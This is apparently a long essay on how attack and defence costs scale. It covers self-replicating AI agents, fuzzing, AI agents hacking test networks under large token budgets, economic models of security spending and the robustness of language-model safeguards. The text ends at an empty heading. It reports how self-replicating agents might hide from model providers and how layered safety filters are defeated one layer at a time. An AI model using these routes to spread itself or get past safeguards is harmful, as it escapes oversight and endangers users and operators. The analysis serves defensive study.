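*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that text-file agents could evolve quickly once they began to spread. An agent can change its own files, and any change that helps it survive or copy itself will become more common. Unlike a virus, it can also redesign itself on purpose. The essay predicts harm on the scale of computer viruses, for example from scams and spam, and describes agents that copy their own weights as a more serious danger.

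One reader of the essay expected the agents to behave like species that produce many offspring and put little effort into each, filling every available niche as soon as any of them could survive. Another suggested running friendly replicators as a kind of immune system. The essay's author doubted this would work, because agents that also have to do something useful would probably lose out to agents that only copy themselves. A more optimistic reader pointed out that fraud and theft are a small part of the economy compared with honest trade, so people might be glad to do business with most self-replicating agents.

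In the growth model, fast copying is an advantage mainly at the start. Suppose one type of agent makes a copy every day and lasts two days on average, while another makes a copy every five days and lasts 50. Their reproduction numbers are 2 and 10. If both need the same limited supply of accounts or servers, the fast type spreads first and levels off when half of them are still free. The slow type can keep growing until only a tenth are free, and by then the fast type can no longer replace its losses. An agent that spends some of its time on useful work could therefore win if people leave it alone for long enough. So could an agent that hides well, and the model gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

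Mutation may also achieve little. The essay's author noted that many evolving lineages die out, and that the outcome depends on how well agents can hide from model providers and how often a change makes them worse. Another reader thought that in early 2026 OpenClaw agents were still too passive, and the models they needed too expensive and too well behaved, for a population to get started. The reader expected this to change within six to nine months, when open-weight models caught up with the best models of the time.

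### What has happened outside tests

As of early December 2026, no AI agent has been publicly documented spreading from machine to machine by itself outside a test. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against the spread of weight-copying agents, which need expensive hardware, than against the spread of text-file agents, which could run unnoticed on a cheap server for a long time.

AI agents have taken part in real attacks. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which its Claude Code agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation. The agent did not replicate itself. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about an AI escaping by itself.

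The first self-replicating agents to spread may well have human help. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a developer who wants to release some on purpose, despite Vitalik Buterin's attempts to explain why this is a bad idea. The essay's author later put the chance of serious harm from such agents during 2026 below 20 per cent, not counting scams that people start themselves.

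## Searching for flaws in software

Most security flaws are accidents, so nobody decides how hard they will be to find. Even so, the effort needed to find them seems to grow much like the effort needed to guess longer passwords. The best evidence comes from fuzzing, a method that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it fail. A crash often means the program has read or overwritten memory it should not have, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

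The simplest fuzzers generate every input at random. Greybox fuzzers also track which parts of the program's code each input reaches, keep any input that reaches new code, and change it further. Suppose a flaw lies behind a check for four particular bytes, and the program compares them one at a time. Random inputs would take about 4.3 billion tries on average to pass the check. A greybox fuzzer might need only about 1,000, because it can keep each correct byte while it guesses the next, as attackers did with password characters on TENEX.

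### Two laws of fuzzing

By 2020 Google was running fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other open-source projects. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how many more machines it would take to keep finding new flaws once programmers had fixed the easy ones. They gathered more than four years' worth of processor time on almost 300 programs, using two popular greybox fuzzers:

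| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, each with a known security flaw | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for one program) | 10 |

They simulated having more machines by dividing their recorded times, so that a flaw found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64 machines. This assumes that the machines can share everything they find instantly and without overhead.

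Böhme and Falk's first law is that finding linearly more new flaws in the same time requires exponentially more machines. When they plotted discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines, a straight line explained 98.8 per cent of the variation for crashes across the OSS-Fuzz programs, and 97.3 or 98.6 per cent for the known flaws in the Fuzzer Test Suite, depending on the length of the search. For counts of newly reached code, the figure was mostly above 95 per cent.

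Some of these fits are weaker evidence than they look. The OSS-Fuzz data cover only one to eight machines, and over that range a straight line would explain about 98 per cent of the variation even in a square-root curve. The one-minute searches of the Fuzzer Test Suite are more convincing because they extend to 256 machines. Over that range, a straight line would explain only about 89 per cent of the variation in a square-root curve, but Böhme and Falk found that it explained 98.6 per cent of the variation in their data.

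The number of useful inputs AFL found grew logarithmically for three of the six programs and slower than logarithmically for the other three. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, progress unexpectedly sped up and then settled into a second logarithmic trend.

The second law is that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. With 512 machines, the time needed to crash 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs would fall from almost six hours to under a minute. But this figure comes from dividing the original time by 512, which is valid only if the machines can share the work perfectly. Böhme and Falk also ran 32 fuzzers side by side. Greybox fuzzers that did not share their useful inputs did little better together than fuzzers that used no feedback.

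### Why the next flaw costs more

Suppose a program has one flaw that a random input triggers one time in ten, another that it triggers one time in a hundred, a third one time in a thousand, and so on. If an input triggers a flaw with probability p, the chance of finding that flaw within n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected number of flaws found is the sum of these chances:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

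After 1,000 inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the first two flaws. It has a 63 per cent chance of having found the third, 10 per cent for the fourth and 1 per cent for the fifth, so the expected number of flaws found is about 2.7. After 10,000 inputs, it has almost certainly found the first three, and the same chances apply to the fourth, fifth and sixth, so the expected number is about 3.7. Every tenfold increase in inputs therefore finds one more flaw on average.

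This result holds only if each tenfold band of rarity has about the same number of flaws. The table compares that case with two others. In the third column, each rarer band has twice as many flaws as the one before. The last column assumes 1,000 flaws, and a random input has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering each.

| Inputs | One flaw in each band | Twice as many in each rarer band | 1,000 equally rare flaws |
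|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 14 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 29 | 95 |
| 1 million | 5.7 | 59 | 632 |
| 10 million | 6.7 | 119 | 1,000 |

If rarer flaws are also more numerous, the returns follow a power law, as they do for Yahoo users' passwords. If all flaws are equally rare, the returns are linear until the flaws start to run out. Böhme and Falk note that their first law also fails if only one flaw is left, because doubling the machines then roughly doubles the chance of finding it, until that chance reaches about 63 per cent.

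Böhme and Falk tested this explanation in a simulation that scattered flaws evenly over 32 doublings of rarity. The chance of discovering a single flaw followed an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, and the curves for 1,000 flaws added up to a straight line. But they inferred the even spread from the straight lines in their data rather than measuring how rare real flaws are, so those lines are not independent evidence for it. The known flaws in the Fuzzer Test Suite do vary enormously in rarity. LibFuzzer found one of them within 20 seconds in all 20 runs and never found two others.

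One plausible reason for such a wide spread is that many flaws appear only when several conditions hold at once. If each condition holds for one input in ten, a flaw that needs three conditions appears once in a thousand inputs, and one that needs six appears once in a million. Each added condition multiplies the difficulty of finding the flaw, as each added character multiplies the difficulty of guessing a password, although nobody chose the conditions to keep searchers out.

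A better fuzzer can trigger the same flaws more often. Cornelius Aschermann, a security researcher whom Böhme and Falk quote, pointed out that better feedback and better ways of altering inputs can cut the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. For example, a fuzzer that uses the grammar of a file format doesn't waste most of its inputs on files that the program immediately rejects. In the first case in the table, a fuzzer that triggers every flaw ten times as often finds one more flaw for the same number of inputs. A fuzzer that makes only the rarest flaws much easier to trigger may find many at once.

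### AI agents with larger budgets

AI agents can search more selectively than a fuzzer because they can read the code, work out where it might be weak and test the idea. In tests, they too seem to need exponentially more computing for each equal gain. AI models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. A token budget is the total number of tokens a model may use on one attempt.

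AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that the institute ran alongside the security company Irregular. They gave models much larger budgets than usual on private sets of hacking tasks, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Each doubling of the token budget raised the models' success rate on AISI's tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8 per cent of AISI's tasks.

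As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points for 25 times as many tokens, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 55 per cent would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

These runs are still cheap. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost less than $1 on average for easier tasks, up to $20 for most harder ones and nearly $100 for a few. If costs rose in proportion to the token limit, a run with a limit of 1.25 billion tokens would cost about $250 on average. Even if costs grow exponentially, they start so low that it takes several more steps to stop a well-funded searcher.

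Irregular proposes judging a budget by its cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this cost first falls as the budget grows, because very short runs almost never succeed. It later rises, because the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or are following a hopeless idea. In AISI's illustration, a success takes at most 40 million tokens with the smaller budget and 167 million with the larger one. The smaller budget therefore produces more successes for the money, but solving a particular hard task may require the larger one.

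AISI and Irregular caution that they tested only cyber tasks, could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it, and made too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. Older models also gained less from larger budgets. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), most models stopped improving long before they reached their token limits.

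A later analysis, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers more models and other subjects. All ten models tested on 71 cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, raising the token budget from 1 to 10 million added about 12 percentage points. But almost doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, and a budget more than 600 times the usual one added about 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical answers.

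AISI suggests that larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an attack. The cyber tests suited larger budgets because the models learned whether they had succeeded and could keep trying. Someone looking for flaws in a real program gets similar feedback when it crashes, but not every crash reveals a flaw that an attacker can use.

How an agent spends its tokens can matter more than how many it has. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, compared agents that had to find a flaw in a real program and produce an input that crashed it. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with different software around it:

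| Agent software | Tasks solved, out of ten | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 | $8.58 |
| EnIGMA | 5 | $21.06 |
| Cybench | 5 | $49.34 |

Cybench spent almost six times as much as OpenCode and solved half as many tasks. Lu and Chen suspect that Cybench and EnIGMA waste tokens because they simply cut off old parts of their history, so the model may have to work out the same things again. Each agent tried each task only once, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, logarithmic returns describe the effect of giving the same agent a larger budget, and a better agent may achieve more with a smaller budget.

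### A different curve for each task

An agent's average success rate can rise smoothly even if the agent doesn't get steadily closer to solving each task. Suppose a test has ten tasks, the first of which takes an agent 100,000 tokens, the second 200,000, the third 400,000 and so on, up to 51.2 million for the tenth. The agent solves a task if its budget for that task is large enough, and otherwise fails. Each doubling of the budget then adds exactly one task, or ten percentage points, although no single task has logarithmic returns.

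Real agents behave somewhat like this. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a 2026 conference paper by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, reports that the average success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget, but that the curve for a single task is S-shaped. The chance of success stays near zero, rises over a fairly narrow range of budgets and then levels off. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports the same shape for models limited in how much they can write per problem.

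The S-curve is steeper for one long attempt than for many short ones. If an agent makes independent attempts with the same small chance of success, it needs about 22 times as many attempts for a 90 per cent overall chance of success as for a 10 per cent chance. The same is true of a fuzzer that tries random inputs to find a single flaw. In one long attempt, an agent can build on what it has learned. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens it needs for a given task varies proportionally much less than it would if the agent made independent attempts. They model the agent's progress as a random walk, in which it moves towards or away from a solution by chance at each step.

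This makes it difficult to predict from small tests what a new model could do with a large token budget. A full evaluation by Jorgensen and colleagues consisted of five runs at each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or as many as 27 billion tokens for one model. Twenty runs capped at a million tokens each were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But new models also solve tasks that no earlier model could, and Jorgensen's team found it hard to predict which ones.

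Averaging the results of repeated independent attempts over many tasks can also give a smooth trend that hides what happens on each task. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied small language models that made many attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If each attempt solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. For a problem with a 50 per cent chance per attempt, the chance of failing ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand. But the average failure rate over all the problems fell as a power law, which is slower.

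The average falls slowly because the hardest problems make up a growing share of those still unsolved. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the failure rate falls as k⁻ᵇ if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The closer b is to zero, the more very hard problems there are and the less each further attempt achieves. If no problem is harder than some fixed limit, the failure rate eventually falls faster than any power law.

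The curve depends partly on the mix of difficulties that the test's writers choose. In the example with ten tasks, adding more tasks that need over 10 million tokens would make the average rise faster at large budgets. The straight line on AISI's tasks therefore does not show that flaws in real software have the same spread of difficulty. Böhme and Falk's OSS-Fuzz data are better evidence of that, because most of those crashes came from ordinary programs that weren't designed as tests.

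How quickly returns diminish here also depends on the unit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, estimates the length of task that a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the best models on cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. A twentyfold increase in budget therefore made the tasks seven times as long, which is much better than logarithmic returns. This corresponds to a power law in which each doubling of the budget multiplies task length by about 1.6.

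Longer tasks also need more tokens because they involve more work, which Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates from inference scaling. An agent that uses ten times as many tokens on a job ten times as large is no less efficient. AISI's percentages count a one-minute task and a ten-hour task equally, which suits someone who wants to know how many of the tasks a model can do, but not someone who would pay more for the longer one.

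### The same expense for attackers and defenders

The exponential increase in machines needed for fuzzing depends on how rare the flaws are, not on who is looking for them. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google no longer finds flaws with 25,000 machines, then runs 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five critical ones. By their first law, both Google and an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

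An attacker with five million machines, twice as many as Google, should find about 0.75 new flaws on average, because a hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings and brings five flaws. (Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding one at about 15 per cent or less, which seems to spread one flaw over those doublings instead of five.)

Someone with many programs to search can avoid much of this work. Suppose there are 1,000 programs, each with one flaw in every band of rarity, as in the first case in the table. Trying 10,000 inputs on one program finds about four flaws, but spreading them across all 1,000 programs, ten to each, finds about 760. *Reset-and-Discard (ReD) Improves Coverage at every Budget under Inference Power-Law Scaling* proves a related result for language models. If a model works on each problem until it succeeds, the number of problems solved grows more slowly than the number of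 attempts, but if it gives up early and moves on, the number solved grows linearly.

This works only while there are fresh programs to search. It helps a criminal who will accept a flaw in any of them, or a company with a lot of untested code, but not a spy who has to break into one particular system or the people who defend that system.

The cost of finding each new flaw can keep rising only if there is always another to find. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that the supply is essentially unlimited in practice. The argument relies partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it ever does something forbidden. But the theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is free of certain flaws, and it does not determine how much the next flaw would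 cost to find.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Spring quotes, agrees that flaws are plentiful but thinks removing the easy ones makes software much more secure. Both views fit the case with one flaw in each band. After a defender fixes the six easiest flaws, infinitely many remain, but the easiest of them appears only once in ten million inputs. Spring recommends putting more effort into distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand an attack, because the search for flaws will never be complete.

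## Arms races: must the defender outspend the attacker?

An attacker and a defender who search the same program with the same tools need about the same effort to find each further flaw. But an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find every flaw that an attacker might. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson calculated how large this disadvantage could be.

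In Anderson's example, Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Testers therefore find a bug about every 1,000 hours. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He can test for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug. Brian, who defends the computer, has the Windows source code, dozens of experts with doctorates and help from allied governments, which together let him do the equivalent of ten million hours of testing a year.

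Brian puts in 10,000 times as much effort as Paddy and finds about 10,000 bugs in that year. This is 1 per cent of the total, so there is a 99 per cent chance that he has missed Paddy's bug and loses. Anderson's own figures, 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, would take ten times as many hours.

If a bug takes T hours on average to appear, the chance that Brian misses it in D hours is e^(−D/T). With T at a billion, he needs this much testing:

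| Brian's testing | As a multiple of Paddy's | Chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 million hours | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 700 million hours | 700,000 | 50% |
| 2.3 billion hours | 2.3 million | 90% |
| 4.6 billion hours | 4.6 million | 99% |

Brian's costs do not grow exponentially here. Every 2.3 billion hours of testing cuts his chance of missing a given bug to a tenth of what it was, which is a good return for anyone who can afford it. But Brian can pay for less than a hundredth of the first 2.3 billion hours.

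Real searches also seem to overlap little. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers do not know about. They estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of them within a year, though the study predates the use of AI agents to find such flaws.

### What the example leaves out

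A repair protects everyone who installs it. If Brian's ten million hours cost $100 each, the total is a billion dollars, but divided among 250 million computers that is $4 per computer. The cost can't be shared this way for programs that only one company uses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that smaller organisations benefit from the security spending of firms such as Apple and Google, but often run so much custom software that they also need to invest in security themselves.

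Not everyone who finds a flaw wants it fixed. Anderson describes an American intelligence agency that discovers one in Windows. The agency could report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese.

Access to the source code makes a defender's hours more productive, but Anderson already counts this in Brian's ten million hours. Those hours would have to be a further 70 times as productive to give Brian an even chance of having found Paddy's bug. Anderson also considers what happens if only 1 per cent of bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers to find one critical bug a year, which is still far less effort than Brian's.

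Many attacks need several flaws in a row. A web browser may run each page in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what the page can do, so an attacker who takes over the page needs another flaw to get out. *The worst truism in information security* gives this as an example of an imperfect but valuable defence. The defender can stop such an attack by fixing any one of the flaws it needs. If the defender has found and fixed half of all flaws, the probability that an attack's three flaws all remain unfixed is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent.

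Brian gains little, though, if Paddy needs a chain of flaws. Brian has found 1 per cent of the bugs, so the probability that he has found none of the flaws in a chain of three is 0.99³, or 97 per cent. Paddy can look for each flaw separately, so finding three takes him about three times as long as finding one, a much smaller increase than three more random characters would add to the work of guessing a password.

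### When both sides spend more

Brian's position would be much better if the stock of flaws were small enough to exhaust. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this case. A program has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker spends A and the defender D, and neither spends more than N, the attacker can expect to know

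S = A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender does not. With ten flaws, the results are:

| Effort | Flaws only the attacker knows, if both sides spend this much | Effort the attacker needs to expect one such flaw, if the defender spends this much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

Equal growth in spending helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Past the halfway point it helps the defender, who has found so many flaws that few are left for only the attacker to find. A defender in this model never has to outspend the attacker, only to spend enough to find every flaw. Paddy and Brian are a very long way from that point.

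Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a larger army can eventually cover the whole border. They do not expect it in missile defence. Suppose ten missiles approach a ship, which fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. On average 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 missiles get through. If both sides double their numbers, 1.8 get through. The number that get through does fall exponentially as the ship fires more interceptors at each missile. With ten missiles, a third interceptor for each cuts it from 0.9 to 0.27. But the attacker can cancel that gain by firing more missiles, and the ship can fire only so many interceptors before they get in each other's way.

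For software, the pattern holds only if the defender can find nearly all the flaws and programmers don't add new ones faster than the defender finds them. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may also make attackers and defenders find the same flaws more often, which would favour the defender.

But the supply of flaws may never run out. Suppose, as in the fuzzing example, that each tenfold band of rarity has one flaw on average, with no rarest band. The defender tries D inputs and fixes every flaw found, and then the attacker tries A inputs. A flaw that an input triggers with probability p survives the defender's search with probability e^(−pD), and the attacker then finds it with probability 1 − e^(−pA). Added up over all bands, the attacker's expected number of flaws is

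log₁₀(1 + A/D).

The number of flaws the attacker can expect to find depends only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, so it doesn't change if both double their spending. An attacker who matches the defender's effort expects to find 0.3 flaws, one who makes ten times the effort expects about one, and one who makes a hundredth of the effort expects 0.004. In this case, unlike in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender has to keep outspending the attacker.

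### More tokens or a better model?

Drew Breunig's April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* reached a similar conclusion about AI agents. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had just tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI reported that the model completed it in three of ten attempts and that no earlier model had completed it.

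Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which Breunig priced at $12,500, and the models were still making progress at that limit. Breunig infers that a defender must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will, and compares this to Bitcoin, where whoever does the most computing wins. Programmers would add a "hardening" stage, in which agents search for flaws until the money runs out. Companies that use the same open-source library could share the cost, though a flaw in a popular library is also worth more to attackers.

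Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), who created the Redis database, replied that proof of work is the wrong analogy. A Bitcoin miner who keeps hashing is certain to find a valid result eventually, but a model that examines the same code repeatedly starts to repeat itself, and after that its intelligence limits what it can find. His example is an old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that arises only when several mistakes combine. Weak models sometimes reported one of the mistakes but did not identify how they fit together. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they made fewer false guesses but still could not find the real problem.

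Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a model has a 10 per cent chance per attempt of finding each of 70 of them but can never find the other 30. It will find about 46 flaws in ten attempts and nearly all 70 in fifty. Breunig is right about the early attempts, when trying again finds many more flaws, and Sanfilippo is right about the later ones, when it finds almost none. If the attacker has a better model that can find those 70 flaws and 20 more, a defender with the weaker model cannot find the extra 20 however much it spends.

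AISI's next major test seems to favour Sanfilippo. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs that broke the network | Median cost | Median time |
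|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, never succeeded, while a slightly newer model always did. But the test does not refute Breunig, because AISI did not establish how Sol would have done with a much larger budget. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

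According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still solved 14 per cent of easy challenges on real software, 15 per cent of medium ones and 17 per cent of hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 per cent. Sol did best on the hard challenges, so the difficulty labels are evidently rough. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "elite" category.

Newer models also tend to gain more from extra tokens, which connects the two views. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview broke the network from April in six of ten attempts, compared with the earlier version's three. That difference could be luck, but the newer version also broke another network in three of ten attempts, and no model had beaten that network before.

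Money spent at different times is therefore hard to compare. If every attempt in April used its full budget, Mythos Preview's three successes cost about $42,000 each. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, which is 250 times lower, on a harder network. The tests differ too much to measure progress reliably, but if the ratio were right, an attacker in November could do for $4,000 the searching that cost $1 million in April. Defenders would have to search again each time a much better model appeared.

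Early access to a new model gives defenders time to do this. At first, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to makers of critical software. The head start ends when attackers get an equally good model, for instance an open-weight one. In its 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found open-weight models six to ten months behind the best models, and later tests showed a smaller gap.

Defenders have used some of that time to patch flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted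 attacks since September, none of which used new weaknesses. These attackers did not need to find unknown flaws, because many organisations had not dealt with the known ones.

A defender may also be unable to use AI as freely as an attacker, an NCSC official argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a hospital could lose a great deal if an agent crashed its systems while repairing them.

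### When further protection stops paying

Most attackers want something worth less than an unlimited search would cost. Breunig accepts that the market value of a working attack sets how much a defender has to spend, and *The worst truism in information security* likewise argues that defenders win once an attack costs more than it earns. A defender can also ask how much protection is worth buying.

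Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), treat this as an ordinary investment problem. Let v be the chance of a breach without further protection, L the loss it would cause, and S(z) the chance that remains after spending z. The firm should choose z to maximise

(v − S(z)) × L − z,

which means stopping when another dollar of protection prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. For the broad families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best spending is never more than 1/e of the expected loss vL. The University of Maryland (2007), where both worked, summarised the limit as 37 per cent.

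For example, suppose every $100,000 a firm spends halves the chance of a breach:

| Expected loss without protection | Best spending | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Nothing | 0% |
| $392,000 | $144,000 | 37% |
| $1 million | $279,000 | 28% |
| $10 million | $612,000 | 6% |

When the expected loss rises tenfold, from $1 million to $10 million, the optimal amount to spend on defence slightly more than doubles, because each spending increase of the same size divides the risk by the same factor. A defender gets the same favourable rate from longer random keys.

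If attackers improve, protection becomes less effective. Suppose the expected loss stays at $1 million but halving the risk now costs $200,000. The best amount to spend rises from $279,000 to $359,000. If halving the risk costs $700,000, the firm should spend nothing on protection, because the first dollar prevents only 99 cents of loss. It would do better to buy insurance or stop storing the data. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a firm should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, which may be too expensive to protect.

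The 37 per cent limit depends on protection working gradually. If a $900,000 system does nothing until it is complete and then prevents every breach, it is worth buying to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. Economists have constructed other curves for which the best spending approaches 100 per cent of the expected loss. The model also leaves out losses to anyone outside the firm, such as customers whose data the attackers steal.

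### Attack and defence in the same unit

In most arms races, the two sides buy different things, so their spending is hard to compare. In machine learning, however, researchers can count both sides' effort in computing operations. The attacker searches for an input that makes a model misbehave. The defender can use adversarial training, which runs such attacks during training and teaches the model to resist them.

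The longest record comes from image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best models are right almost every time, but an attacker who changes each pixel very slightly can often fool them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured how resistance to these attacks grows with model size, training data and computation. Their best model was right on 74 per cent of attacked images, three percentage points better than the previous best. They predicted that further gains would be slow and would level off at about 90 per cent.

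Logarithmic returns would have no such ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered images and estimated that human performance would also level off near 90 per cent, because some no longer clearly showed the original object. Part of the remaining gap therefore came from a fault in the test, and more computing could not have closed that part.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), the AI safety organisation FAR AI directly compared attackers and defenders of language models. The researchers attacked models of many sizes that classified text, for instance as spam or not. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool unless they had received adversarial training. The attackers' success rose smoothly with the computing power they used, even against adversarially trained models.

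Attackers also got more from additional computing than defenders did. When the defender doubled the computing for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate with less than twice as much. If, for example, the attacker needs 1.5 times as much for each of the defender's doublings, then after ten doublings the defender uses 1,024 times as much computing as at the start and the attacker only 58 times. Under this power law, more training still raises the computing each attacker needs, but by a smaller factor than it raises the defender's. Howe and colleagues found signs, however, that larger models might eventually give the defender the advantage. The defender also needs to do the training only once, while each attacker needs computing for every attack.

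Defenders can also use more computation when the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had two reasoning models use more computation before answering. In many of their tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero without adversarial training. There were important exceptions, particularly where the rules the model had to follow were ambiguous.

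Such curves can look too good if the attacker does not adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. When they tailored their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

Developers now often surround a model with filters that check what goes in and what comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported that such filters cut the share of simulated attacks that got through from 86 to 4.4 per cent, using 23.7 per cent more computing. A 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut the added computing 40-fold compared with a simpler filter of the same kind by sending only suspicious conversations to the most demanding checks. These filters gain far more security for each unit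 of computing than adversarial training does.

But an attacker may be able to defeat layered filters one at a time, just as they can guess the two halves of a WPS PIN separately. In *STACK* (2025), FAR AI researchers tested attacks on their own layered filters. Ordinary attacks never got through, but an attack that dealt with one layer at a time succeeded on 71 per cent of the test requests. The researchers advise developers not to reveal which layer has blocked a request.

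Human attackers nonetheless need more effort than before. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says its experts took ten minutes to find a general way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for a model released six months later. They still succeeded, as they had with every system they tested.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

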